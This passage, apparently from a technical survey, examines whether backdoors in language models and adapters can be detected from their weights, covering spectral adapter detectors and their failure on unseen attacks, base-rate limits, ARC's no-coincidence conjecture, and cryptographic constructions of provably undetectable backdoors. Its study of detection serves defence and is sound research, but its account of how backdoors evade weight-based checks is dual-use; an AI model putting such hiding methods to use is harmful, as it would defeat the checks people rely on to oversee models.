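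For every backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a harmless control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. No method ranked "hate" or the whale words high for the corresponding controls. For a LoRA backdoor that switches off refusals, however, words such as "illegal" and "unethical" ranked high, but they ranked just as high for the control, which had only learned to refuse. One could infer from these words that fine-tuning had affected refusal, but not that a trigger could switch it off.

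The same problem arose when they searched for the trigger. They ranked every vocabulary word by how strongly it matched the input directions that fine-tuning had changed in the matrices that read from the token vectors. For some backdoors the trigger came first or second, but it ranked just as high in the control. The model had learned to detect the string because the string was in its training data, whether or not it caused anything.

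Zhong and Raghunathan's results are slight evidence of the same effect. Their backdoors began to work after about 250 training steps, but in the models with a single or combined trigger, the monitor already flagged every triggered prompt after 100 steps.

Ordinary fine-tuning also leaves strong directions in the weight difference. In popular chat models, Zhong and Raghunathan found directions associated with mathematics, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. So an outlier in the difference is no more suspicious in itself than one in a full weight matrix, and someone still has to find out what its direction does.

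### Twenty numbers for each adapter

A classifier trained on labelled adapters could learn which changes are typical of backdoors. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected a backdoor to concentrate the adapter's change in a few directions, because it often links a simple trigger to a simple response. They measured this with five statistics of ΔW:

- the largest singular value
- the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values
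- the largest singular value's share of the sum of all singular values
- the entropy of the singular values, which is high when they are nearly equal
- the kurtosis of the matrix entries, which is high when a few entries are unusually large.

If an adapter has 16 equal singular values, the largest one's share of their sum is 0.06 and the entropy is 2.77. If one is ten times as large as each of the others, the share rises to 0.40 and the entropy falls to 2.30.

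They computed these statistics for the query, key, value and attention-output matrices of one layer, which gave a signature of 20 numbers, and used logistic regression to turn the signature into a score. They trained a separate detector for each of three base models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B, using 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters. Each detector correctly classified all of its 100 test adapters, half of which had backdoors.

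The test adapters were new, but they had much in common with the training adapters. Both sets used the same two triggers, the rare string "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", and the same poisoning rates of 1%, 3% and 5%. The four data sets used for the clean test adapters had all been used for training adapters too. Both sets also had the same layer and rank. The experiment shows that the detector can recognise new adapters from the same production process.

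Different statistics also worked best for different base models. Alone, kurtosis had an average AUC of 0.98 for Llama but only 0.79 for Gemma, where entropy was best. The largest singular value and the norm were weak for every base model, with average AUCs between 0.57 and 0.65. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues conclude that backdoors shift the statistics within each model family, but that backdoored adapters do not form a single cluster across families.

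### Attacks outside the training set

*Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on attacks and adapter types missing from the training data, using a public collection of 13,300 adapters from *PEFTGuard* (2024). PEFTGuard's detector is a neural network that takes the raw changes to the query and value matrices as input, about a billion numbers per adapter for Llama-2-7B. Z-PEFT instead computes 16 spectral statistics for each attention head, separately for the query change, the value change and their sum, and feeds the resulting 49,000 or so numbers into a logistic regression.

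In one experiment, they trained the detectors on three kinds of attack on a news classification task and tested them on a fourth. The table shows the AUC.

| Trigger left out of training | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard | Five statistics from one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.366 |
| Rare words | 0.926 | 0.822 | 0.445 |
| Sentence structure | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.460 |
| Writing style | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.602 |

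PEFTGuard's training was limited to 24 hours, enough for almost three passes through the data, so it might have done better with more time. The last column is for an earlier version of the method of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, with five numbers instead of 20. The collection also contains only query and value matrices. The five-number version did poorly even on the attacks it had been trained on, with an AUC of 0.45 for rare words and 0.41 for sentence structure, so the change of attack alone can't explain its failure. These results don't show how the 20-number version would have done.

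Z-PEFT had an overall AUC of 0.999 on new adapters from configurations used in training. When the researchers left all adapters of one rank out of training, the AUC stayed at 0.96 or higher for every rank from 8 to 2,048. But when they left out an attack called Alpaca, the AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.635.

The worst case was AdaLoRA, a LoRA variant that distributes rank among the matrices during training. When the training data included AdaLoRA examples, the detector separated clean and backdoored AdaLoRA adapters perfectly. Without them, the AUC was 0.263, so in about 74% of pairs of one clean and one backdoored adapter, the detector scored the clean one as more suspicious. Pitzalis and colleagues suggest that the way AdaLoRA allocates rank changes the spectrum. If so, the detector had learned what a normal spectrum looks like for the other adapter types and wrongly applied that standard to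 AdaLoRA.

Their accuracy figures are also hard to apply in practice. They set the threshold using the actual number of backdoored adapters in each test set, which someone screening downloads would not know.

### When backdoored adapters are rare

These test sets contain many backdoored adapters, but a public repository probably contains few. Suppose one adapter in 10,000 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 99% of backdoored adapters and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. In a repository of a million adapters, the expected counts are:

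| | Adapters | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 100 | 99 |
| Clean | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 flags, about 1%, are correct. Catching the last backdoored adapter would hardly change that share, because almost all the flags come from clean adapters. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000.

No published test of an adapter detector comes close to establishing such a rate. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of clean adapters has about a one in thirteen chance of flagging none in a sample of 50, the number in each of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' test sets. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would require testing about 30,000 clean adapters without a false alarm, more than twice the size of the *PEFTGuard* collection.

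A detector with a high AUC can also miss many backdoored adapters. Z-PEFT's average AUC in the table above is 0.943. At that AUC, if the scores of clean and backdoored adapters followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of clean adapters would catch only about 46% of the backdoored ones.

Screening can still be useful as a first step. In the example, it reduces a million adapters to about 10,000, which could then go through a slower test that runs the model. If the second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, about half of the remaining flags would be correct. Two tests based on similar spectral statistics would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the second should use a different kind of evidence. A test that runs the model may not need the exact trigger. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA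 Adapter Backdoors*, trained a backdoor to respond to one reference to an RFC, a type of internet standards document, and found that any other RFC reference also activated it.

### Backdoored and missing base models

All these comparisons assume that the base model is clean. If an attacker put a backdoor into the base and fine-tuning left it unchanged, both sets of weights contain it, so subtracting one from the other cancels it out. A harmless adapter for that base would correctly pass the test, but anyone who loaded the two together would be running a backdoored model.

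Often there is no trusted base. A developer may have trained the model from scratch or may not disclose where it came from, and *ToxScreen* withholds the original from its testers. Zhong and Raghunathan tried their monitor without subtraction on the five models with poisoned feedback, taking the singular vectors from the fine-tuned weights. It flagged every triggered conversation for two of the models but only 7%, 43% and 45% for the other three, even though the researchers allowed a false positive rate of about 10%. They suspect that the monitor missed the rest mainly because of noise left over from the starting weights.

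## Must hidden function leave a statistical trace?

When a test finds nothing in a model's weights, a different statistic might still reveal the hidden structure. It is also possible that no statistic reveals it, or that one does but takes far too long to compute. The question of whether hidden function leaves a trace therefore splits into three:

- Does a given statistic, such as the largest singular value, reveal it?
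- Does any statistic reveal it?
- Does any statistic reveal it that a computer can calculate efficiently, in a time that grows at most like a fixed power of the model's size?

The tests described so far all use specific statistics. How well any statistic could detect the structure depends on how much the distributions of models with and without it overlap.

### Statistical distance

Let P be the distribution of clean models and Q the distribution of models with hidden structure. A test flags some sets of weights and passes the rest. The statistical distance between P and Q is the largest difference that any test can achieve between the shares it flags of the two kinds of model:

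D(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σ |P(w) − Q(w)|.

Here A ranges over all collections of models and w over all individual models. The distance D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The false positive rate and the miss rate of the best possible test add up to 1 − D. For a pattern of strength 0.6 in a noise matrix, El Alaoui and Jordan calculated a smallest possible total error of 0.76, so the distance is 0.24.

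If D is zero, every test flags both kinds of model equally often, however long it runs. If D is close to 1, an almost perfect test exists: flag a model whenever its weights are more probable under Q than under P. But computing those probabilities may be infeasible. Suppose a noise matrix comes from a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that stretches a short random seed into a long list of random-looking numbers. A 256-bit seed can produce at most 2^256 different matrices, a tiny fraction of all possible noise matrices, so the distance from true noise is practically 1. The obvious test is to try every seed, which takes about 10^77 attempts. If the generator is secure, no efficient test does noticeably better than guessing.

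### Learning from a random teacher

Thamm and colleagues used a student that imitates a teacher with random weights to show that a random-matrix analysis can miss learned information, but the example supports a stronger conclusion. If the teacher's weights come from the same distribution as the student's starting weights, and training turns the student into an exact copy of the teacher, then the weights of trained students have the same distribution as those of untrained networks. The distance between the two distributions is zero, so no test that uses only these weights can tell trained students from untrained networks, even though the trained students have learned to compute exactly what their teachers compute.

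Subtracting the starting weights helps less here than it did for a lazily trained network, where it revealed the learned part. If the teacher's weights are independent of the student's starting weights, the difference is another noise matrix with twice the variance. We can tell from it that training changed the weights, but its spectrum still follows the Marchenko-Pastur law. To see what the student has learned, we have to compare it with the teacher or run it on the teacher's task.

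Thamm and colleagues conclude that the usefulness of random-matrix tests depends on the data. They argue that image classifiers learn rules that fit into a low-rank matrix, which can be distinguished from noise. They leave open how far this holds for other tasks.

### Structure between layers

Two layers can each look like pure noise and still work together. Let G be a 1024 by 256 matrix with independent Gaussian entries of variance 1/1024, and let the next layer be its transpose, Gᵀ. Without an activation function in between, the two layers multiply their input by GᵀG. Transposing a matrix only rearranges its entries, so the entries of Gᵀ are also independent Gaussians with the same variance. No test that uses only one of the two matrices can therefore distinguish it from noise.

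A test that uses both matrices can compute the trace of their product, the sum of its diagonal entries. When the second layer is Gᵀ, the trace is the sum of the squares of all 262,144 entries of G, which is close to 256. If the second layer were an independent noise matrix, the trace would be a sum of 262,144 products with random signs, each of typical size 1/1024. These would mostly cancel, giving a trace with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The trace for the transposed layer is therefore more than 500 standard deviations from the value expected by chance.

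The pair also has a recognisable function, which is to roughly reproduce its input. It does this because the columns of G have lengths close to 1 and are almost perpendicular, so GᵀG is roughly the identity matrix. For an input of length 1, the pair returns the input plus an error of length about 0.5. Two independent layers would return only noise of about the same length as that error.

The trace does not detect every such pair. If the second layer also applies a random rotation R, the pair rotates its input instead of copying it, and the trace no longer stands out, although the squared norm of the product still does.

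| Second layer | Trace of the product | Squared norm of the product |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 0 ± 0.5 | 64 |
| Gᵀ | 256 | 320 |
| RGᵀ | 0 ± 1.1 | 320 |

Testing all pairs of layers is not enough either. If layers A and B are independent random rotations and a third layer, C = (BA)ᵀ, undoes them both, then any two of the three matrices are independent random rotations. No test on pairs can distinguish these layers from noise, yet their product CBA is the identity. The same construction with ten layers leaves any nine of them independent.

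In these examples, multiplying the layers together is a fast and decisive test. But real networks have activation functions between the layers, and the tester doesn't know which relation to look for. For some hidden structures, such as certain sparse patterns or those built with cryptographic tools, researchers have good reasons to believe that a slow test exists but no efficient one does.

### A game between attacker and defender

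Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied which kinds of functions allow a reliable defence against backdoors. Their defender receives a model together with one input and has to decide whether that input is a trigger. This is easier than judging a model from its weights alone. They chose it because earlier work had constructed backdoors that nobody can detect efficiently without such an input. The game has four steps:

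1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class. Each function in the class assigns 0 or 1 to every string of n bits.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from the distribution of inputs.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must say which. The defender can read the full description of the function.

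A class is defendable if some strategy wins with high probability against every attacker.

The order of the first two steps is essential because an attacker who knew the trigger before choosing f could make the backdoor undetectable. For example, suppose each function outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. The attacker could choose an original function that outputs 1 on the trigger and a backdoored function that outputs 1 on a random input. In both cases, the defender would see a function with its 1 at a random place and an unrelated input. The statistical distance between the two cases would be zero, so the defender could only guess.

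### Defence with unlimited computing time

For a defender with unlimited time, the answer depends on the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible assignment of 0s and 1s. Christiano and colleagues proved that if the VC dimension d is large, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

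max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ(dε) stands for a quantity proportional to dε, up to constant factors. The defender therefore wins almost always if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

The attack behind this limit uses only d inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible assignment of outputs. The attacker flips the output at the trigger, and the resulting function leaves no trace because it is another ordinary member of the class.

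The defence checks whether the model's answer on the suspicious input fits its other answers. The defender runs the model on a random sample of inputs and uses the results to predict its answer on the suspicious one. The sample has only about 1/(5ε) inputs, so the chance that it includes one where f and f* differ is at most about one in five. The defender repeats this with many fresh samples and flags the input if most predictions contradict the model's answer. For d = 1,000 and an ε of one in a million, the defender's chance of losing is provably at most about 1.5%.

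This guarantee is of little use for large neural networks. Their VC dimension is usually at least comparable to their number of weights, so for a model with a billion weights, the guarantee covers only backdoors that affect far fewer than one in a billion inputs. The prediction method in the proof also takes exponential time.

### Defence in a reasonable time

An efficient learning algorithm for a class can replace the slow prediction method, so every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable. The converse is false, although the counterexample is artificial. The table shows known results for some classes when ε is small enough.

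| Class of functions | Defender with unlimited time | Efficient defender |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiently learnable classes | Wins | Wins |
| Small decision trees, uniformly random inputs | Wins | Wins after evaluating one tree |
| Small circuits of logarithmic depth | Wins | Unknown |
| All small circuits | Wins | Cannot reliably beat guessing, under cryptographic assumptions |

In a small decision tree, a rare backdoor must leave a visible mark. Such a tree tests one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, a fraction 2^(−k) of them reach a given leaf at depth k. Suppose the original and backdoored trees each have at most 1,000 leaves and differ on at most 2^(−40) of all inputs, about one in a trillion. Suppose also that the trigger reaches a leaf at depth k in the original tree and k* in the backdoored one. The two trees disagree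 on every input that follows both of these paths, and these inputs make up at least 2^(−k−k*) of the total, so k + k* must be at least 40.

A random input has at most a 0.1% chance of reaching depth 20 or more in the original tree, so k is almost always below 20 and k* is above it. The defender can therefore flag any input that reaches depth 20. This takes a single evaluation and needs no other data. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it depends on how the function computes its answer.

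Circuits made of logic gates are far more flexible, and any neural network on a digital computer corresponds to one. The attacker can start from a function whose outputs look random, change its output only at the trigger, and then obfuscate the circuit. Obfuscation rewrites a circuit so that no efficient algorithm can tell which of two circuits with the same behaviour it came from. Christiano and colleagues proved that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing against this attack. The backdoor still leaves a trace, since a defender with unlimited time would almost always win. This is because the attacker changes only one input in 2^n, while the VC dimension of small circuits grows much more slowly than 2^n.

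A backdoor can escape simple mechanistic checks without any cryptography. One such check looks for inputs that give some gate an unusual combination of signals. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats it. The original function outputs 1 only if the last two bits are both 1. The backdoored version differs on exactly one input, in which the last bit is 0 and all others are 1. Read's formula for the backdoored version spreads this rare condition over many gates, and on random inputs every gate receives every combination of signals with probability at least 1/8. Rewriting the formula exposes a part that is almost never active, so a more careful check could still detect this backdoor.

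### The no-coincidence conjecture

These attacks deliberately hide a change to a function. A separate question is whether surprising behaviour must have some structure behind it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, mathematicians would expect an explanation, even if nobody could prove it.

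Eric Neyman's 2025 paper for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), *A computational no-coincidence principle*, presents a precise version of this idea, a conjecture that ARC researchers formulated in 2023. The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate, and so the whole circuit, maps different inputs to different outputs. Such a circuit C, with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros.

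There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random permutation, each would have a chance of about 2^(−n) of giving such an output. The chance that none does is

(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

For n = 20, this probability is about 1 in 10^455,000. Neyman suggests drawing random circuits with n² layers of n gates each. Fewer than 10^70,000 such circuits exist at this size, so we would not expect any to have the property by chance. Some do have it, such as the circuit that flips every bit, whose structure explains why.

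According to the conjecture, there is an efficient algorithm V that reads a circuit and a piece of advice and accepts or rejects. For every circuit with the property P, some reasonably short advice makes V accept, but for 99% of random circuits, no advice does. V only has to detect structure that could be responsible for the property, not prove that the circuit has it.

The conjecture requires only that the advice exist, even if no one can find it efficiently, so obfuscation does not refute it. For an obfuscated circuit, the advice could include the original circuit and the random numbers used to obfuscate it, and V could check them by repeating the obfuscation. If the conjecture is true, the structure behind such a coincidence always leaves a trace that is easy to check but may be very hard to find.

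Even then, V would not be a backdoor detector, because it separates circuits with a particular kind of structure from random ones, and clean models are not random either.

### Arguments for and against the conjecture

If V had to reject all random circuits without the property, instead of 99% of them, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, the claim that every yes-or-no problem with short, checkable proofs for its "yes" answers also has them for its "no" answers. Most complexity theorists and the ARC researchers believe this claim is false. The ARC researchers consider the 99% version much more plausible because most random objects look random in many ways. For instance, V can accept a circuit with an unusual mix of gate types without determining whether it has the property.

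In the online discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, one critic argued that many mathematical truths have no explanation shorter than checking them, citing Gödel's speed-up theorem, by which some short statements have only extremely long proofs. The ARC researchers replied that a reason need not be a proof, and that the principle applies only to coincidences too unlikely to expect in any circuit. Another commenter asked why a circuit drawn at random from those with property P should have a short explanation. In ARC's experiments with small circuits, the structure responsible for P was immediately obvious. It is unknown whether this remains true for large circuits.

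ARC had also proved a version of the principle for triangles in random graphs. If a graph has far more triangles than expected by chance, short advice lets a fast algorithm recognise it as unusual. The researchers thought this case was too simple for them to learn much about circuits from it.

Neyman expects that, if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute it, because nobody could rule out a circuit that has the property by chance. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a 2025 follow-up, leans towards the view that the conjecture is false, but points out that a disproof would show that NP differs from coNP, and so that P differs from NP, which is still an open problem.

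### From circuits to neural networks

The Alignment Research Center has since moved towards a more practical goal. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes that every network has an explanation, roughly no longer than its weights, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output. The estimate should be at least as accurate as one made by running the network on random inputs for the same amount of time, but the algorithm must not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones.

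Suppose a simple calculation predicts that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 half of the time, while the true share is 49%. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 inputs. Perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give a 1. The explanation would then identify which bits matter, and the algorithm would check the combinations. There is no deeper reason for the 49%, so even a complete explanation leaves some details to direct calculation.

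Language models raise a further difficulty because they learn facts about the world. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), the former ARC researcher David Matolcsi gives the example of a model that continues "Barack" with "Obama". Nothing inside the model explains why this pairing is correct, because the pairing comes from the training data. Matolcsi doubts that a clear line separates such facts from behaviour that needs an explanation. In a 2026 reply, ARC accepts simple facts about the data as given but now aims to explain everything the network computes from them.

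The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) results so far are mainly about random networks. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) describes an algorithm that estimates the average output of simple networks more efficiently than sampling, on average over random weights. It acknowledges that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of a network with learned structure, and that obfuscation could make analyzing finished weights hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to monitor training and record each new structure as it enters the weights.

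## Can a backdoor be made indistinguishable from a clean model?

Modern cryptography produces data that look random to anyone without the key. If a backdoor could be hidden in the same way, no efficient test could detect it, including tests that nobody has invented yet. Researchers have proved that such backdoors exist for a few simple kinds of network, provided that certain problems are as hard for computers as most experts believe. It is less clear how much of this applies to networks trained in the ordinary way.

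### Black-box and white-box undetectability

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the definitions that later work uses. In its setup, a client pays an outside company to train a classifier. An honest company runs an agreed training algorithm and returns a classifier h, while a dishonest one runs a different algorithm that produces a classifier h̃ and a secret key. Anyone with the key can flip h̃'s answer on any input by changing the input slightly.

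The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm A can tell the two companies' products apart. The difference

|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]|

is called A's advantage. It has to be negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every further power as the problem size n grows. For black-box undetectability, A may only run the classifier on inputs of its choice. For white-box undetectability, A reads all the weights. In both cases the reference distribution is the output of the honest training algorithm.

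The definition covers behaviour as well as weights. A could measure the classifier's accuracy, for instance, so an undetectable backdoor cannot noticeably lower it.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that every training algorithm has a black-box undetectable backdoor under the weak assumption that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist. Their backdoored model checks each input for a digital signature that only the key's owner can produce. Someone who reads the weights may notice this check, but without the key they cannot efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree.

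### Extra variance in a secret direction

The white-box results apply to networks that keep part of their random starting weights. In the simpler case, the network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons with random weights, and training only sets a threshold for the neurons' average output. In a clean network, each neuron's weights g are plain Gaussian numbers. In a backdoored one, they have extra variance θ along a secret direction s, a unit vector that involves only k of the d inputs. The tester sees the weights of t neurons and has to decide between two hypotheses:

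clean: g ~ N(0, I)

backdoored: g ~ N(0, I + θ s sᵀ).

Statisticians call this problem sparse PCA detection. It resembles the setting in which Baik and colleagues found the outlier threshold, except that the special direction is sparse.

Suppose the network has 10,000 neurons and 10,000 inputs, and the secret direction has 30 nonzero entries of equal size. The top eigenvalue of the weights' covariance matrix separates from the bulk only if θ is above 1. Tests that use the sparsity can detect a smaller θ. The table gives the smallest θ that each kind of test can detect. The first two rows leave out constants and logarithms.

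| Test | Detectable θ | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search over sparse directions | √(k/t) | 0.05 |
| Best known efficient tests | k/√t | 0.3 |
| Top eigenvalue | √(d/t) | 1 |

The middle row follows from looking at one input at a time. The weights on each of the 30 secret inputs have variance 1 + θ/30, which is 0.01 above 1 when θ = 0.3. But a variance estimated from 10,000 neurons has a standard error of 0.014, which is larger than that excess, and the tester doesn't know which 30 of the 10,000 inputs to combine.

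At this size, the omitted factors matter. There are about 10^96 directions with 30 nonzero entries of equal size and either sign. Along any one of them, pure noise rarely gives a variance above 1.04, but the largest variance among all 10^96 is about 1.3. Exhaustive search therefore works only for θ above roughly 0.3. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) puts the limit for efficient tests at k√(log d / t), which is 0.91 here, again without a constant. The gap between exhaustive search and efficient tests is probably a factor of three or less in this example, and it widens as the number of nonzero entries grows.

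The lemma that Goldwasser and colleagues use allows any θ that stays bounded as the network grows, but this range is too wide. At θ = 2, the top eigenvalue in the example would be about 4.5, clearly above the noise edge at 4, so an ordinary spectral test would detect the backdoor. The guarantee can hold only for smaller values of θ.

A small θ also makes the backdoor less useful. The trigger adds a multiple λ of the secret direction to the input, and the proof requires λ to be larger than 1/θ. For an input of length 1 and θ = 0.25, the trigger is more than four times as long as the input. The average output of random ReLU neurons grows with the length of the input, whatever its direction. At λ = 5, the trigger raises this average from 0.40 to 2.27 in the backdoored network and to 2.03 in a clean one. Adding any other vector of the same length would raise the average almost as much, so the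 owner of the key has little advantage over anyone else.

### Bands that the spectrum cannot show

The second white-box construction uses random Fourier features, a method that passes the input through many random cosine waves and trains only the weights that combine them:

h(x) = sign Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)).

In a clean network, the vectors gᵢ are Gaussian. In a backdoored one, their projections onto a secret direction cluster in narrow, evenly spaced bands, while the vectors stay Gaussian in all other directions. Because the cosine is periodic, shifting an input along the secret direction can reverse the sign of every feature at once, which reverses the network's output.

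To tell the two kinds of network apart, one has to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors (CLWE). The tester receives pairs (y, z) in which y is a Gaussian vector. The number z is either uniformly random between 0 and 1 or equal to

γ (y · s) + e (mod 1),

where s is a secret unit vector, γ is a large constant and e is a little noise. Without the "mod 1", ordinary regression would find s. With it, only the fractional part remains, and nearby values of y · s can give completely different values of z. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved in 2021 that an efficient solution would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in any lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the difficulty of this problem.

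With eight bands per standard deviation, the variance along the secret direction differs from 1 by less than one part in 10^500, so the singular values look like those of noise and a spectral test has practically nothing to detect. But someone who knows the direction can see the bands in a histogram of the projections onto it.

In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the construction with standard scientific software. They ran statistical tests on the weights and outputs of backdoored and clean models and found no detectable difference, as the theorem predicts. They ran only a limited set of tests, so this is weak evidence that other tests would also find no difference.

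Here, too, the attacker may gain little. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports an observation by Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn that outsiders can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples for this network than the key provides. (An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to produce a wrong answer.) The theorem proves that nobody can efficiently detect the key, but it does not prove that the key lets its owner do anything others can't.

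### How safe are the hardness assumptions?

If P equalled NP, computers could find these secret directions efficiently whenever the weights contain enough information to identify them. Both white-box guarantees therefore depend on unproven assumptions, one of which is stronger than the other.

The hardness of sparse PCA rests on the planted clique problem. A clique is a group of nodes in a graph that are all connected to each other. The problem is to tell whether someone has added a large clique to a random graph in which each pair of nodes is connected with probability one half. With 10,000 nodes, the largest clique that arises by chance has about 21 nodes, so a planted clique of 50 is unmistakable once found. But known efficient methods need a clique of around 100 nodes, the square root of the total, up to a constant factor.

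Planted clique is easier than the problems on which encryption usually relies. A search through all groups of 22 nodes would reveal the planted clique. The group size grows only with the logarithm of the number of nodes, n, so the search takes n^(O(log n)) time. This running time is called quasi-polynomial, and it grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than an exponential. In the example, the search would still cover about 10^67 groups.

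Sparse PCA also has algorithms that run in less than exponential time. Choudhary and colleagues point out that these algorithms rule out a negligible advantage in the cryptographic sense. Guarantees based on sparse PCA, including the one for random ReLU networks, establish only that a tester's advantage vanishes as the network grows, with no bound on how fast.

The difference matters if a tester can examine many models. Suppose the advantage were 1/√d, or 1% for a network with 10,000 inputs. A verdict on one model would be barely better than a guess, but a tester with about 10,000 independently made models from the same supplier could combine the verdicts to judge the supplier fairly reliably. With a negligible advantage, this would not work for any reasonable number of models.

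The Exponential Time Hypothesis is that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. Refuting it would not by itself break either assumption. Both rule out only polynomial-time algorithms, and an algorithm can be faster than exponential without being polynomial, like the quasi-polynomial search for planted cliques. A faster algorithm for 3-SAT also may not help with lattice problems, because rewriting a lattice problem as 3-SAT produces a formula with many more variables than the lattice has dimensions.

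### A secret that leaves almost no trace

Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger kind of undetectability for a different kind of backdoor. Their networks can have many layers, but the first must be an untrained random Gaussian matrix that maps n inputs to a much smaller number m of outputs. The later layers may be trained, as long as they neither stretch nor shrink differences between their inputs too much. The secret is a vector z of +1s and −1s that the first layer maps close to zero. Adding z to any input therefore gives a quite different input with almost the same output.

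Every such matrix has vectors of this kind. With n = 100 and m = 10, about a billion of the roughly 10^30 vectors of plus and minus ones produce ten outputs that are all below 1% of their typical size. A trainer can generate the matrix together with one such vector. This slightly favours matrices that have more of these vectors than usual, which is the only trace it leaves in the weights. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that the number of these vectors varies little from matrix to matrix, so the statistical distance between backdoored and honest networks is at most √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. No test can distinguish the two with a larger advantage, however long it runs. The hardness assumption is needed only for the claim that others cannot efficiently find such a vector, or even one nearly as good.

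With a million inputs and 100 outputs, √(m/n) is 0.01. In the paper's demonstration, the first layer reduces the 784 pixels of a clothing image to 256 numbers, so √(m/n) is 0.57. A bound that large excludes very little. Bogdanov and colleagues leave precise estimates for particular networks to future work.

In a separate experiment with 100 inputs, the secret vector produced outputs around 10^8 times smaller than the smallest that three search algorithms could find. The statistical guarantee no longer holds for a secret this extreme, because an exhaustive search would expose it. The paper suggests that efficient tests might still fail, but does not prove it. A normality test on the rows of a backdoored matrix found nothing unusual, but this test uses only the sizes of the entries and not their arrangement, which is where the secret is encoded.

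### Obfuscated networks

Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) used indistinguishability obfuscation to plant backdoors in general networks. Obfuscation of this kind, which rewrites circuits, also defeats every efficient defender in the game of Christiano and colleagues. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026), the method converts a network into a Boolean circuit, adds the hidden function to the circuit and converts the result back into a network. Under cryptographic assumptions, the backdoor is white-box undetectable.

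This result is limited in practice because, according to Bogdanov and colleagues, the honest models used for comparison in the proof must also contain obfuscated circuits. A tester who receives an obfuscated network cannot tell whether it has a backdoor, but would have good reason to ask why someone obfuscated it. Obfuscation is also still far too slow for practical use. Kalavasis and colleagues did not build a working example on a real architecture, so no detector could be tested on one.

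### Pretrained classifiers with added noise

Choudhary and colleagues designed a backdoor for ordinary image classifiers that sits in the fully connected layers at the end of a trained network. It adds variance along secret sparse directions and hides it with plain Gaussian noise. They proved that distinguishing the backdoored network from the same network with only the noise added is at least as hard as sparse PCA detection. The proof covers every efficient test that reads the weights, including tests designed with full knowledge of the attack.

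The reference distribution consists of trained networks with noise added to some of their weights. Eggen and colleagues object that such weights do not occur naturally. Choudhary and colleagues had already argued that a detector should judge a model by what it does. If a noise-added network gives the same answers as the clean original, a sound detector must classify it as clean. The detector must then also classify the backdoored network as clean, because it cannot distinguish that network from the noise-added one. In their experiments, the noise-added and original networks gave the same answer on 97.2% to 99.97% of the images.

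This argument is valid for a detector that must never flag a harmless model, but a model repository doesn't have to meet that requirement. If ordinary training never produces such noise, the repository can reject every network that shows it without harming honest developers. A tester who has the original network could subtract its weights and see that someone had added noise to certain columns. The theorem proves only that this tester could not tell whether the noise hides a backdoor. It does not establish whether someone without the original could notice the noise.

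The logarithm in the hardness assumption must also be dropped at the sparsity used in the experiments, where k is the square root of d. In the running example, which has 100 nonzero entries, the formula k√(log d / t) gives a limit of 3.0, but the top eigenvalue already detects any θ clearly above 1.

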